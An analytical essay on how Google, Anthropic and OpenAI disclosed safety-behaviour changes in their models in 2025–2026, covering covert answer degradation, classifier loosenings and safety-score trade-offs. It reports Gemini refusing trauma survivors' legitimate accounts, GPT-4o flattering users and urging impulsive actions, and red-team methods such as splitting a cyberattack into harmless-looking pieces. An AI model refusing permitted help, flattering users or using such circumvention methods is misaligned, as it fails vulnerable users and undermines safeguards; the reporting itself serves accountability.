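Jack Darcy, a software developer and security researcher in Brisbane, Australia, was building VOXHELIX, AUDIOHELIX and VIDEOHELIX. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, survivors of sexual violence could use the platform to record their experiences and turn them into structured reports for legal purposes. One of the tools produced audio and formal documents from unfiltered accounts. Darcy said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the apps.

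A post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, gives an account that matches Darcy's. The app had its own safety filter, which users could switch off. Before the update, the model responded to users who did so with "compassion, structure, and clarity." Afterwards it refused to engage or produced boilerplate, even though the developer had disabled all of Google's adjustable filters.

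Those filters block answers in categories such as sexually explicit material and hate speech, at a threshold the developer chooses. Google Cloud's current documentation, *Safety and content filters*, describes the "OFF" setting as no automated blocking of responses. Techzine concluded that the update had made the filter settings unusable, but the settings may have worked as before while the model itself refused more. Switching off a filter does not undo a model's training, and the reply quoted in the forum post, "I can't help with that," reads like a refusal the model wrote.

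The model now refused even general mental health support, according to Darcy, as reported by Techzine. Practitioners reported getting stuck during intake interviews while clients were partway through telling their stories. Another developer's app, InnerPiece, for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse, began showing users messages that their experiences were too explicit to process. A person who has finally described an assault could easily take such a message as a judgment on them. Many of the apps' users had probably never heard of the model behind them.

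The evidence of harm comes from the developers. Nobody has published a count of the people affected or a test of the same accounts on both models, although the forum post included an offer to give Google redacted examples. Still, the complaints appeared within days of the switch and describe the same failure in more than one app.

Google may also have had a reason to be stricter, since a survivor's detailed account of rape can resemble a request for violent sexual fiction, and the model cannot verify who wrote it. That might justify the refusals in general, but it would not explain why Google gave therapists no time to prepare for them.

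Google told reporters it was aware of Darcy's report but did not explain the cause, according to Techzine. Someone later updated the title of the *Urgent Feedback* thread to note that Google had formally responded after eight days. In June, users there were still complaining that Google had not clarified whether they could rely on its model names.

### What "preview" and the date each implied

One reply to the trauma survivors' post argued that the preview was only for feedback and testing, not for real products. Even a critic of the redirect conceded in the same discussion that "preview" policy technically allowed it. A company offers a preview so it can keep changing the model, and developers who build on one accept some risk.

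Google's later documentation gives developers more protection. According to a user's quotation from it in *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND*, preview models "may be used in production", and Google will give at least two weeks' notice before deprecating them. The quoted text uses a September 2025 model as its example, so it does not show what Google had promised in May. The notice policy also might not cover redirects, since Google could argue that it has not deprecated anything if the old name still works, even though the model behind it is gone.

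Google's conduct makes it hard to treat the March preview as a test version. The company charged for it, and Kilpatrick's post advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro powered the coding agent of the software company Cursor. The trauma app's developer was discussing a contract with Google worth five figures a month.

The "03-25" in the name also gave developers reason to expect a fixed model. In the industry, a dated name usually identifies a snapshot, and Google had other names for models it intended to replace. In September 2024, for example, it moved gemini-1.5-pro-latest to a newer version.

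Developers had also tested their products against that model. In the *Urgent Feedback* thread, one developer reported that internal tests were now consistently failing, and another reported that a tool for comparing legal texts had broken. Without a version of the model that stays the same, a developer whose test fails cannot easily tell whether their own code or the model caused the failure.

### The loosening that Google measured

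The same spring, Google reported a change in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in preview on April 17, produced output that violated Google's content rules more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), a short document similar to a system card, gives the results of automated tests on the preview and on the stable version released in June. The tests measured how often the model's answers broke Google's policies, which cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

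| Change from Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percentage points | April preview | June stable version |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Violations, image prompts | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

An increase of 4.1 points means about 41 more violations per 1,000 test answers. The card does not give the starting rate, so a reader cannot tell whether violations rose by a tenth or doubled.

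Google attributed the change to its work on making the model follow instructions, and wrote that new models were more willing to answer prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused." Google staff who reviewed the flagged answers by hand found that the additional violations were overwhelmingly either false alarms by the automated test or "not egregious," mostly sexually suggestive or hateful content that users had explicitly requested for creative work such as historical fiction. Staff outside the development team ran a separate evaluation and found that Flash was about as safe as its predecessor. Google's account is plausible, but the company did not publish the flagged answers, so outsiders could not check it.

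In April, Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the policy group Secure AI Project, had criticized Google for publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results late (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). The criticism also applies to Flash. The day after Flash came out, Google's report on it was still "coming soon," so developers could build on the model before they could read how its safety behavior had changed.

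Google published figures for the Pro update too. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in a version dated three days after the redirect, compares both Pro versions with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations on text prompts were 8.6 points lower with the May version and 7.0 points lower with the March version. The May version also did better at following instructions while remaining safe. Google listed "over-refusals" as one of the model's two main safety limitations but gave no rate for them.

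These tests were poorly suited to detecting what happened to Darcy's apps. If a model wrongly refuses to write up a survivor's account, the refusal breaks no content rule, so it can only lower the violation rate or leave it unchanged. Google marks a lower rate in green as an improvement. The loosening of Flash, by contrast, appeared in red, with an explanation.

Developers also had more choice about Flash. They had to select the new model by name, and Google kept 2.0 Flash available until June 2026. They probably had this choice more because 2.0 Flash was a stable release than because the new model was looser. Even so, a developer who disliked the looser model could stay with the old one for more than a year, while Darcy had to find a replacement after the apps failed.

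### Google's notice practice since then

Since May 2025, Google has usually given some warning before replacing or withdrawing a preview model. The dates below come from its changelog, including a later copy in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/changelog.txt* (2026).

| Preview model | Announced | Took effect | Notice | Old name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (03-25) | May 6, 2025 | May 6, 2025 | None | Redirected |
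| Gemini 2.5 Pro (05-06) | June 5, 2025 | June 26, 2025 | 21 days | Redirected |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 26, 2026 | March 9, 2026 | 11 days | Redirected |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (09-2025) | March 10, 2026 | March 31, 2026 | 21 days | Shut down |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 7, 2026 | May 25, 2026 | 18 days | Shut down |

Google gave less than the promised two weeks' notice for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer pointed this out under Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* and asked for three more days. In the same thread, someone who appears to work for Google said that calls to the old model would return an error after March 9. According to the changelog, Google redirected them to Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. An error would have stopped an app but alerted its developer. A redirect keeps the app running on the new model, even if nobody has tested the app with it.

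The October 2026 redirect that Facchini recorded was harder to detect than the one in May 2025, when the API's responses at least included the substitute model's name.

Google now tells developers more about how a replacement behaves. By February 19, 2026, more than two weeks before the Gemini 3 Pro redirect, it had published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which compares the new model with the one it would replace. Text violations rose by 0.10 points, and Google described unjustified refusals as low. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reported a 1.17-point rise over the previous version and again described such refusals as low. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards updated as recently as November 5, 2026. These averages still would not warn someone in Darcy's position, because a model that rarely refuses overall can still refuse most accounts of rape.

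Developers can find such problems themselves if they have time to test. In *Breaking changes migrating from 2.0-flash-lite to 2.5-flash-lite*, a service that used Gemini to sort and moderate uploaded images reported that the replacement model seemed unusable for sensitive pictures. Google had announced the old model's retirement in advance, so the service found the problem while that model was still running.

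Google's notices cover model replacements much better than changes to the filters around the models. Around the time Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro, users of AI Studio, its website for testing and building with Gemini, complained of stricter filtering. One wrote in *New Censorship in Google AI Studio* that more than half of their responses were being blocked, including some with no explicit content. Blocked answers used to stop partway through, but now they appeared in full and then vanished, which suggests that a separate filter was checking the finished text. Posters in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* said this happened even with the safety settings disabled, and asked Google to restore the old checks or fix the settings.

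These users posted because they were unhappy, so their complaints do not show how common the problem was. Google's changelog for March 2026 has entries on AI Studio's billing plans and spending caps, but none on its safety checks.

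## Claude Fable 5 in 2026, with one hidden restriction and several announced relaxations

Anthropic was more open than Google about most of its filter changes in 2026, and it announced three rounds of loosening for its Claude Fable models between August and November. But when it launched Fable 5 in June, it set the model to give some AI researchers weaker answers without telling them.

### Weaker answers without a notice

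Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners and offered Fable 5 to everyone, with extra safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Another classifier screened for distillation, the use of a model's answers to copy its abilities into another model.

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the API instead blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason in a machine-readable category. Developers could opt in to an automatic fallback, which the API recorded in its response. In each case, whoever sent the request could tell that a safeguard had acted.

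Anthropic treated requests for help with building frontier AI models differently. According to the original system card, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026) the day after the launch, the safeguards for these requests would "not be visible to the user." Fable 5 would answer the request itself instead of handing it to another model, but the answer would be worse. To weaken it, Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, apply steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it works), or use a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of weights.

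The restriction covered work such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that train a large model. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The company said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards.

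Anthropic disclosed this policy on the day it took effect, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but did not tell users when the policy affected them. A researcher who found the paragraph would know that some of Fable 5's answers might be deliberately weak, but not which ones.

### The objections and the reversal

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected the objections that AI researchers and policy experts posted within hours. Some objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an "under the table" way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade answers without telling the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the launch. Ball also thought the policy would strengthen the argument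 that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power between them. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the policy would hurt people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Both objections would also apply to a restriction that users could see. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argued by contrast that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models but had made a serious mistake in hiding how it withheld that help.

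Hiding the safeguard also created practical problems. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether Fable 5 was bad at the task, the prompt was unclear, or Anthropic had weakened the answer, and might have spent days looking for an error in their own work. People flagged by mistake would not have known to complain, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that such mistakes were rare.

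On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison (2026) reports in a follow-up post that ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's developer account on X, then wrote that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week and that users would see each fallback. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

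Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, and the new version opens with a changelog. Many of that day's entries are small, such as American spellings and mislabeled charts, but the longest concerns the safeguard. According to that entry, Anthropic changed how the safeguard behaves and rewrote the section on it to describe a fallback to an Opus model. It also removed a footnote about models with the earlier version, and deleted "further" from another section because this safeguard no longer differed in kind from the rest. On June 25, Anthropic made a second set of corrections, one of which changed the summary's rating of the risk posed by the model's own misbehavior from "low" to "very low" to match the body.

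Readers can tell from the changelog that something important changed, but not that the first version was hidden from users. The rewritten section also no longer includes the 0.03 percent estimate. Readers who want the original wording must find a saved copy or a quotation such as Willison's.

The least visible change to Fable in 2026 was a tightening, so a rule that required stronger disclosure only for loosening would not have covered it.

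### Whether disclosure helps people get around safeguards

ClaudeDevs explained that Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one. Someone who sees a fallback knows the attempt failed, can reword the request and try again, and may eventually learn where the boundary lies. A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand repeated attempts, and building one that does takes time.

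Without that feedback, an attacker cannot easily tell a blocked attempt from a poor answer. Anthropic said this let it target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly, with very few false positives. The reversal gave up that advantage, and the spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers, though the company did not say how many more.

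The argument is plausible, but later tests suggest that a visible safeguard can also be strong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, describes an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model. The attacker can tell when the safeguards block it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5 had.

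An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known cyberattacks. It sent more than 6,500 requests but never got a complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. The testers succeeded in four sessions by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. These results concern the cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic had strengthened for months, so they don't prove that Anthropic could have built an equally strong visible safeguard for AI research by June 9.

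The probing argument also applies to only some kinds of disclosure. An attacker can use a notice that a particular request failed, or a list of borderline examples. The bare fact that a safeguard exists is much harder to use, and Anthropic had already published it. An overall error rate is not much help either, since it doesn't identify the requests that get through.

Visible safeguards have a security benefit too, because outsiders can find and report their weaknesses. At the end of June, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through the reporting platform HackerOne. Researchers could hardly have found ways around a safeguard that gave no sign of whether it had worked.

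### A tightening announced one day ahead

Amazon researchers had already found one such weakness. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

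Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, announced that Fable 5 would return the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but Anthropic warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

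The post therefore described both kinds of error, but incompletely. The 99 percent figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic did not estimate how many more harmless requests the classifier would block. One day is short notice for developers who need to test their software, but Fable 5 had already been unavailable to them for more than two weeks, so the change did not interrupt a running service.

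### The biology update

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) calls Anthropic's August 7 biology update a loosening, while Anthropic described it as an improvement that reduced false positives. Both descriptions fit, because Anthropic had chosen to launch Fable 5 with a very broad classifier that it knew would block many harmless questions. Building a more precise one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

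The notice clearly described the changes for users, including a drop of about 85 percent in biology fallbacks, but gave much less information about risk. Anthropic had sought feedback on the new rules from experts inside and outside the company, and wrote that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which can serve good or harmful ends. It did not give a false-negative rate for the old classifier or the new one, so "generally" could mean that the new classifier misses one harmful request in a thousand or one in twenty. The difference matters a great deal because, according to the same post, the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon.

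Customers also got no advance warning from the post, because the update took effect when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had said since June that it would work on making its classifiers more precise, so customers could expect some loosening, but they couldn't know when it would come or how large it would be. Suppose a health app used Fable 5 with automatic fallback. Before August 7, Opus 5 would have answered most of its users' questions about symptoms. Afterwards, Fable 5 would have answered many of them, with no change to the model's name. The new answers may well have been better, but the app's developer would have had no chance to test them before users saw them.

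### Fable 5.1 and the search for software flaws

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with looser cybersecurity limits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* first states that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before," and later that users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. These figures measure different things, because interventions include justified ones as well as false positives.

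Anthropic also described the biology update differently in the post than it had in August, when it reported 85 percent fewer biology-related fallbacks. This time it wrote that the safeguards fired 85 percent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the August figure could include harmful requests that the classifier no longer catches, but a customer could easily read both as the same result.

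Part of the reduction in cybersecurity came from a rule change. Anthropic now allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in software, though not to develop ways of exploiting them. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 may search source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Anthropic considers searching binaries more commonly an offensive technique because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Opus 5 already followed the same rule.

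In June, the government had restricted Fable 5 because of its ability to identify vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique. Two months later, Anthropic allowed much of this work. That was consistent with its argument in June that much less capable models could find the same flaws. But the September announcement did not mention this history, which would have helped readers judge how significant the change was.

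Anthropic also had a commercial reason to loosen the limits. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that the interventions were one reason his company's users wanted to rely less on Claude. Such a company will probably announce a popular loosening even if no rule requires it, but it has less reason to publish how much the loosening reduces safety.

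### A more accurate classifier or a more permissive rule

A company can reduce fallbacks by making its classifier more accurate, so that it lets more harmless requests through without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic did some of this in September with Fable 5.1, which interfered less with secure coding, repairs to known flaws and responses to attacks, all of which are benign under its rules.

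Anthropic can also keep the same classifier and change the threshold for blocking requests. Its classifiers have a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they block in case some are harmful. Narrowing the margin reduces false positives and, unless the classifier also improves, tends to increase false negatives. The August update seems to have combined a narrower margin with a better classifier.

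Changing the rule is different, because the company allows something it used to prohibit. When Fable 5 refused to search source code for flaws, the classifier was working as Anthropic intended. After the rule changed, the same refusal would have been a false positive. A company that changes the rule can therefore report fewer mistakes even if its classifier is no better at recognizing harmful requests.

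A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. A model receives one million requests, 1,000 of them from people who intend harm and could use the answers to cause it. The safeguards send 50,000 requests, or 5 percent, to a weaker model. Two updates would each reduce this number to 20,000. Update A makes the classifier more accurate, while Update B permits a type of request that the company used to block and that comes mostly from people with good intentions.

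| Invented figures, per million requests | Before | Update A: more accurate classifier | Update B: more permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fallbacks | 50,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless requests sent to the weaker model | 49,010 | 19,010 | 19,300 |
| Harmful requests sent to the weaker model | 990 | 990 | 700 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 10 | 300 |

The company could truthfully announce "60 percent fewer fallbacks" for either update. Reporting false positives instead would hardly help readers tell the updates apart, because they fall by about 61 percent in both cases. But Update B raises the false-negative rate from 1 percent to 30 percent and lets through 300 harmful requests, while Update A keeps the rate at 1 percent and lets through 10.

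Even a published false-negative rate could be misleading if the company measured it against the new rule. Update B permits 290 of the harmful requests, so the company might no longer count them as misses. It would then report 10 misses out of the remaining 710 harmful requests, or 1.4 percent. For a fair comparison, it would have to test the old and new safeguards on the same requests, labeled the same way.

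Update B might still be the right decision. It lets almost 30,000 harmless requests reach the better model, and the people sending the 290 additional harmful requests might gain little if other models would answer them anyway. But people outside the company cannot weigh the benefit against the risk if they only know about the benefit.

The actual launch figures for Fable 5 were similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic said that fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to harmless work. The same article reports that an outside partner tested for false negatives by sending Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. The partner found that the model complied with none of them, even with 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards.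 This is reassuring, but only for the kinds of request tested.

### Evidence in the system card but not in the announcement

Anthropic published more evidence about Fable 5.1's safeguards in the system card than in the announcement. The system card includes a test of recall, the share of harmful cybersecurity examples that the classifiers flag. Anthropic says the classifiers "fully saturate" this test, which means they flagged all or nearly all of the harmful examples, for a false-negative rate at or near zero.

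The August biology post lacked this kind of evidence. But the evidence provides little information about the effect of the rule change, because the test covers only activities that Anthropic still restricts. The rules allow an attacker to use Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in source code, so the test would not count that as a miss. A test of individual requests might also fail to detect an attack divided into harmless-looking pieces, like the one Trajectory Labs carried out.

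The system card also reports a loosening that the announcement left out. Anthropic tested both models on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the classifiers it uses in production. Through the API, with no system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmful answers to about 3.1 percent of the requests and Fable 5.1 to about 5.3 percent. On Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, both rates were below 0.5 percent.

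Fable 5.1 also did worse than Opus 5 on this test through the API, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs. The model would refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, so the figures may overstate the danger. Still, a developer who offers the model to the public without safety instructions would want to know about the increase. Anthropic announced that the safeguards would interrupt users less often, but this developer had to read the system card to learn that the model had become more likely to answer harmful requests.

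### Fable 5.2 and who gets advance warning

Anthropic continued to loosen its safeguards with Fable 5.2, released on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. These statements can both be true if the classifiers became more accurate, but the 55 percent figure doesn't show whether they did, because it doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones. It also can't simply be combined with September's 60 percent figure, which referred to false positives in one place and interventions per session in another.

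Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that need fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos through verification programs, which Anthropic had recently expanded. These organizations choose the looser limits, whereas ordinary customers got the August update to Fable 5 automatically. Ordinary customers had more control over the looser limits in Fable 5.1, because developers had to select that model by its new name.

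Of the changes Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1, a tightening came with the clearest advance warning. To prevent distillation, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Existing accounts could still do this for the time being, but Anthropic told them the limit would apply to everyone with future models and published instructions for adapting. It expected the change to affect custom software used by a small number of customers. The biology update was unlikely to break anyone's software, and Anthropic gave no date for it in advance.

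## OpenAI's release notes and model names

Anthropic described most of its changes to Fable in separate posts. OpenAI also keeps running lists of changes in its model release notes, mainly for ChatGPT users, and its *Changelog*, for developers who use the API. Both are useful for following new models, features and prices, but they are much less reliable as a record of what the models will and won't do.

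### How OpenAI words its entries

Nine entries in the release notes from April 2025 to August 2026 concern safety behavior, although OpenAI did not always present them that way.

| Entry | Subject | Direction | OpenAI's wording | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 25, 2025 | GPT-4o update | Loosening, unintended | "subtle changes to the way it responds" | Same day |
| Apr 29, 2025 | GPT-4o rollback | Tightening | "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)" | A day after the rollback began |
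| June 6, 2025 | o4-mini rollback | Tightening | "an increase in content flags" | During the rollback |
| Sept 12, 2025 | Model Spec | Both | "Updated refusal style to safe completion" | With the new text |
| Oct 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant and distress | Mostly tightening | "better recognize and support people in moments of distress" | Start of rollout |
| Oct 27, 2025 | Model Spec on well-being | Mostly tightening | "strengthen guidance for supporting people's well-being" | With the new text |
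| Dec 18, 2025 | Model Spec on teenagers | Tightening | "clearer boundaries" | With the new text |
| Mar 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Loosening | "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats" | Same day |
| Aug 18, 2026 | Model Spec on teenagers and other topics | Unclear | "additional clarity" | With the new text |

OpenAI published none of these entries before making the change described. The advance notice it gives ChatGPT users, like the notice it gives developers, covers the retirement of models. On January 29, 2026, for example, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on February 13, and in May it gave o3 users 90 days' notice.

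OpenAI described its deliberate tightenings plainly, as with the December rules for teenagers, but its two deliberate loosenings are harder to recognize. It mentioned "safe completion" last in a list of changes, and "dead ends" could mean many things. Two examples are not much evidence of a policy, and OpenAI had a particular reason to publicize its mental health safeguards after the Raine family sued.

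The October 3, 2025 entry also shows how one note can cover two changes. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, which was a tightening, and changed which model handled conversations with signs of acute distress. It had been sending these conversations to its reasoning models, which take longer to work through an answer. From October 3, it would send them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or automatic selection. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Instant now performed "just as well" on these conversations but included no scores, so readers couldn't check whether the new routing gave people more or less protection.

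Later that month, OpenAI described a Model Spec revision as stronger guidance on well-being. In the same entry, it said that models may sometimes treat a tool's output as having "implicit authority." An agent normally treats text from a web page or file as information, not as instructions. Under the revision, it could follow instructions in such text if doing so matched what the user wanted and avoided unintended side effects. OpenAI called this a clarification, but a developer worried about malicious instructions hidden in web pages might call it a loosening.

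### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

In its release notes of April 25, 2025, OpenAI promised that GPT-4o would be "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes." Users soon found that it praised them extravagantly. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant or even divine, and asked when the company would explain how its models changed from day to day.

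OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. It connected this behavior with emotional over-reliance and risks to mental health. OpenAI had not written a rule permitting any of this, but the model now encouraged ideas that it would previously have been more likely to question. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter explanation, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

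According to the May post, OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of good answers and then rewarding it for answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new measure had weakened the one that limited flattery.

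OpenAI's tests before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no launch test that specifically measured sycophancy. It released the update based on the positive results. OpenAI began rolling it back on April 28, three days after release.

Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to treat problems with a model's personality and behavior as "launch blocking," meaning they can stop a release even if other tests go well. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice," which had not been a primary focus of its work.

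OpenAI also promised to tell users about future changes to ChatGPT's models, whether or not they seemed subtle, and to explain known limitations. It admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

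### The o4-mini snapshot

About a month later, OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, without adding an entry to either list. Readers of the release notes first learned of it on June 6, when OpenAI announced it was withdrawing the snapshot after less than a week. The company had intended the snapshot to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring tools had detected more content flags.

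The entry is a single sentence. OpenAI did not report how many more flags there were, what kinds of content triggered them or how many people had used the snapshot. The model may have produced more prohibited material, or the tools may have flagged more answers only because the answers were longer. A school or company that had used o4-mini that week had no way to tell whether it should review the answers.

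OpenAI's monitoring worked better here than its launch tests had for GPT-4o, since the company caught the problem itself. It also gave its reason for the rollback. But its disclosure was worse, because o4-mini's users had no reason to connect an odd answer with an update, whereas GPT-4o's users at least knew in April that something had changed.

A rule requiring stronger notice before a loosening would not have helped in either case, because OpenAI believed it was changing the model's personality in one and the length of its answers in the other. OpenAI could have followed a rule to announce every new snapshot. It could also have published its findings after each rollback, as it did for GPT-4o but not for o4-mini.

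### What "fewer dead ends" meant

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, with GPT-5.3 Instant. The release note never uses the word "refusal," but OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), says the model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals." The post includes an example in which a user asks for help calculating an arrow's path over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant first explained at length that it could not help with hitting a real target. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked for the arrow's weight and the bow's strength.

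Few people would object to that change. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) shows that the new model also did worse than the old one on several safety tests. The scores below are the percentage of answers that did not break OpenAI's content policies. For the simulated conversations, OpenAI had an artificial user respond to the model over many turns and checked every answer.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change in points |
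|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 85.2 | 78.1 | −7.1 |
| Sexual content | 92.6 | 86.6 | −6.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 96.5 | 92.6 | −3.9 |
| Self-harm | 92.3 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
| Mental health, simulated conversations | 100.0 | 98.5 | −1.5 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 92.0 | 91.1 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Extremism | 97.9 | 98.1 | +0.2 |
| Hate | 85.1 | 86.8 | +1.7 |
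| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 95.2 | 99.2 | +4.0 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 83.2 | 92.1 | +8.9 |

The share of unacceptable answers on sexual content nearly doubled, from 7.4 to 13.4 percent. OpenAI built the tests from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also said the worse results on graphic violence and violent wrongdoing had low statistical significance. For self-harm, it had seen no increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users, and it planned to investigate why the test results differed.

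OpenAI wrote in its summary of the results that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on average than GPT-5.2 Instant but better than GPT-5.1 Instant. On the eight tests without simulated conversations, however, GPT-5.3 Instant's unweighted average is slightly lower than GPT-5.1 Instant's, at 90.5 against 90.9. OpenAI's statement is true when the three tests with simulated conversations are included, and OpenAI may also have weighted some tests more heavily.

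The system card doesn't establish that the scores fell because OpenAI reduced refusals. Retraining can affect many behaviors, and the large improvement on nonviolent wrongdoing shows that the model did not become more permissive everywhere. Still, a reader of the launch post would have wanted to see the reduced refusals and the lower scores reported together. The post has a section on limitations, as OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o rollback, but it covers stilted Japanese and Korean and the model's tone. The lower scores appear only in the system card, which the post refers readers to at the end.

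The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reported both the reduction in refusals and the weaker safety results, so some readers did learn of them from the press.

The card also reports that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 10.1 points lower on a health measure that OpenAI described as "emergency-triage behavior," especially knowing when to ask for more information before referring someone to care. A web version of the card gives the same figure but describes it only as poorer behavior "in seeking context before referral," so a reader could easily miss that the weakness involved emergencies.

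Paying ChatGPT users could keep GPT-5.2 Instant until June 3, while other users got the new model without that option. Developers could use the new model through the API, but OpenAI described its extra safeguards against sexual content as something it deploys "in ChatGPT," so the developer of a homework app, for example, could not assume that the same safeguards would protect the app's users.

### Snapshots and aliases

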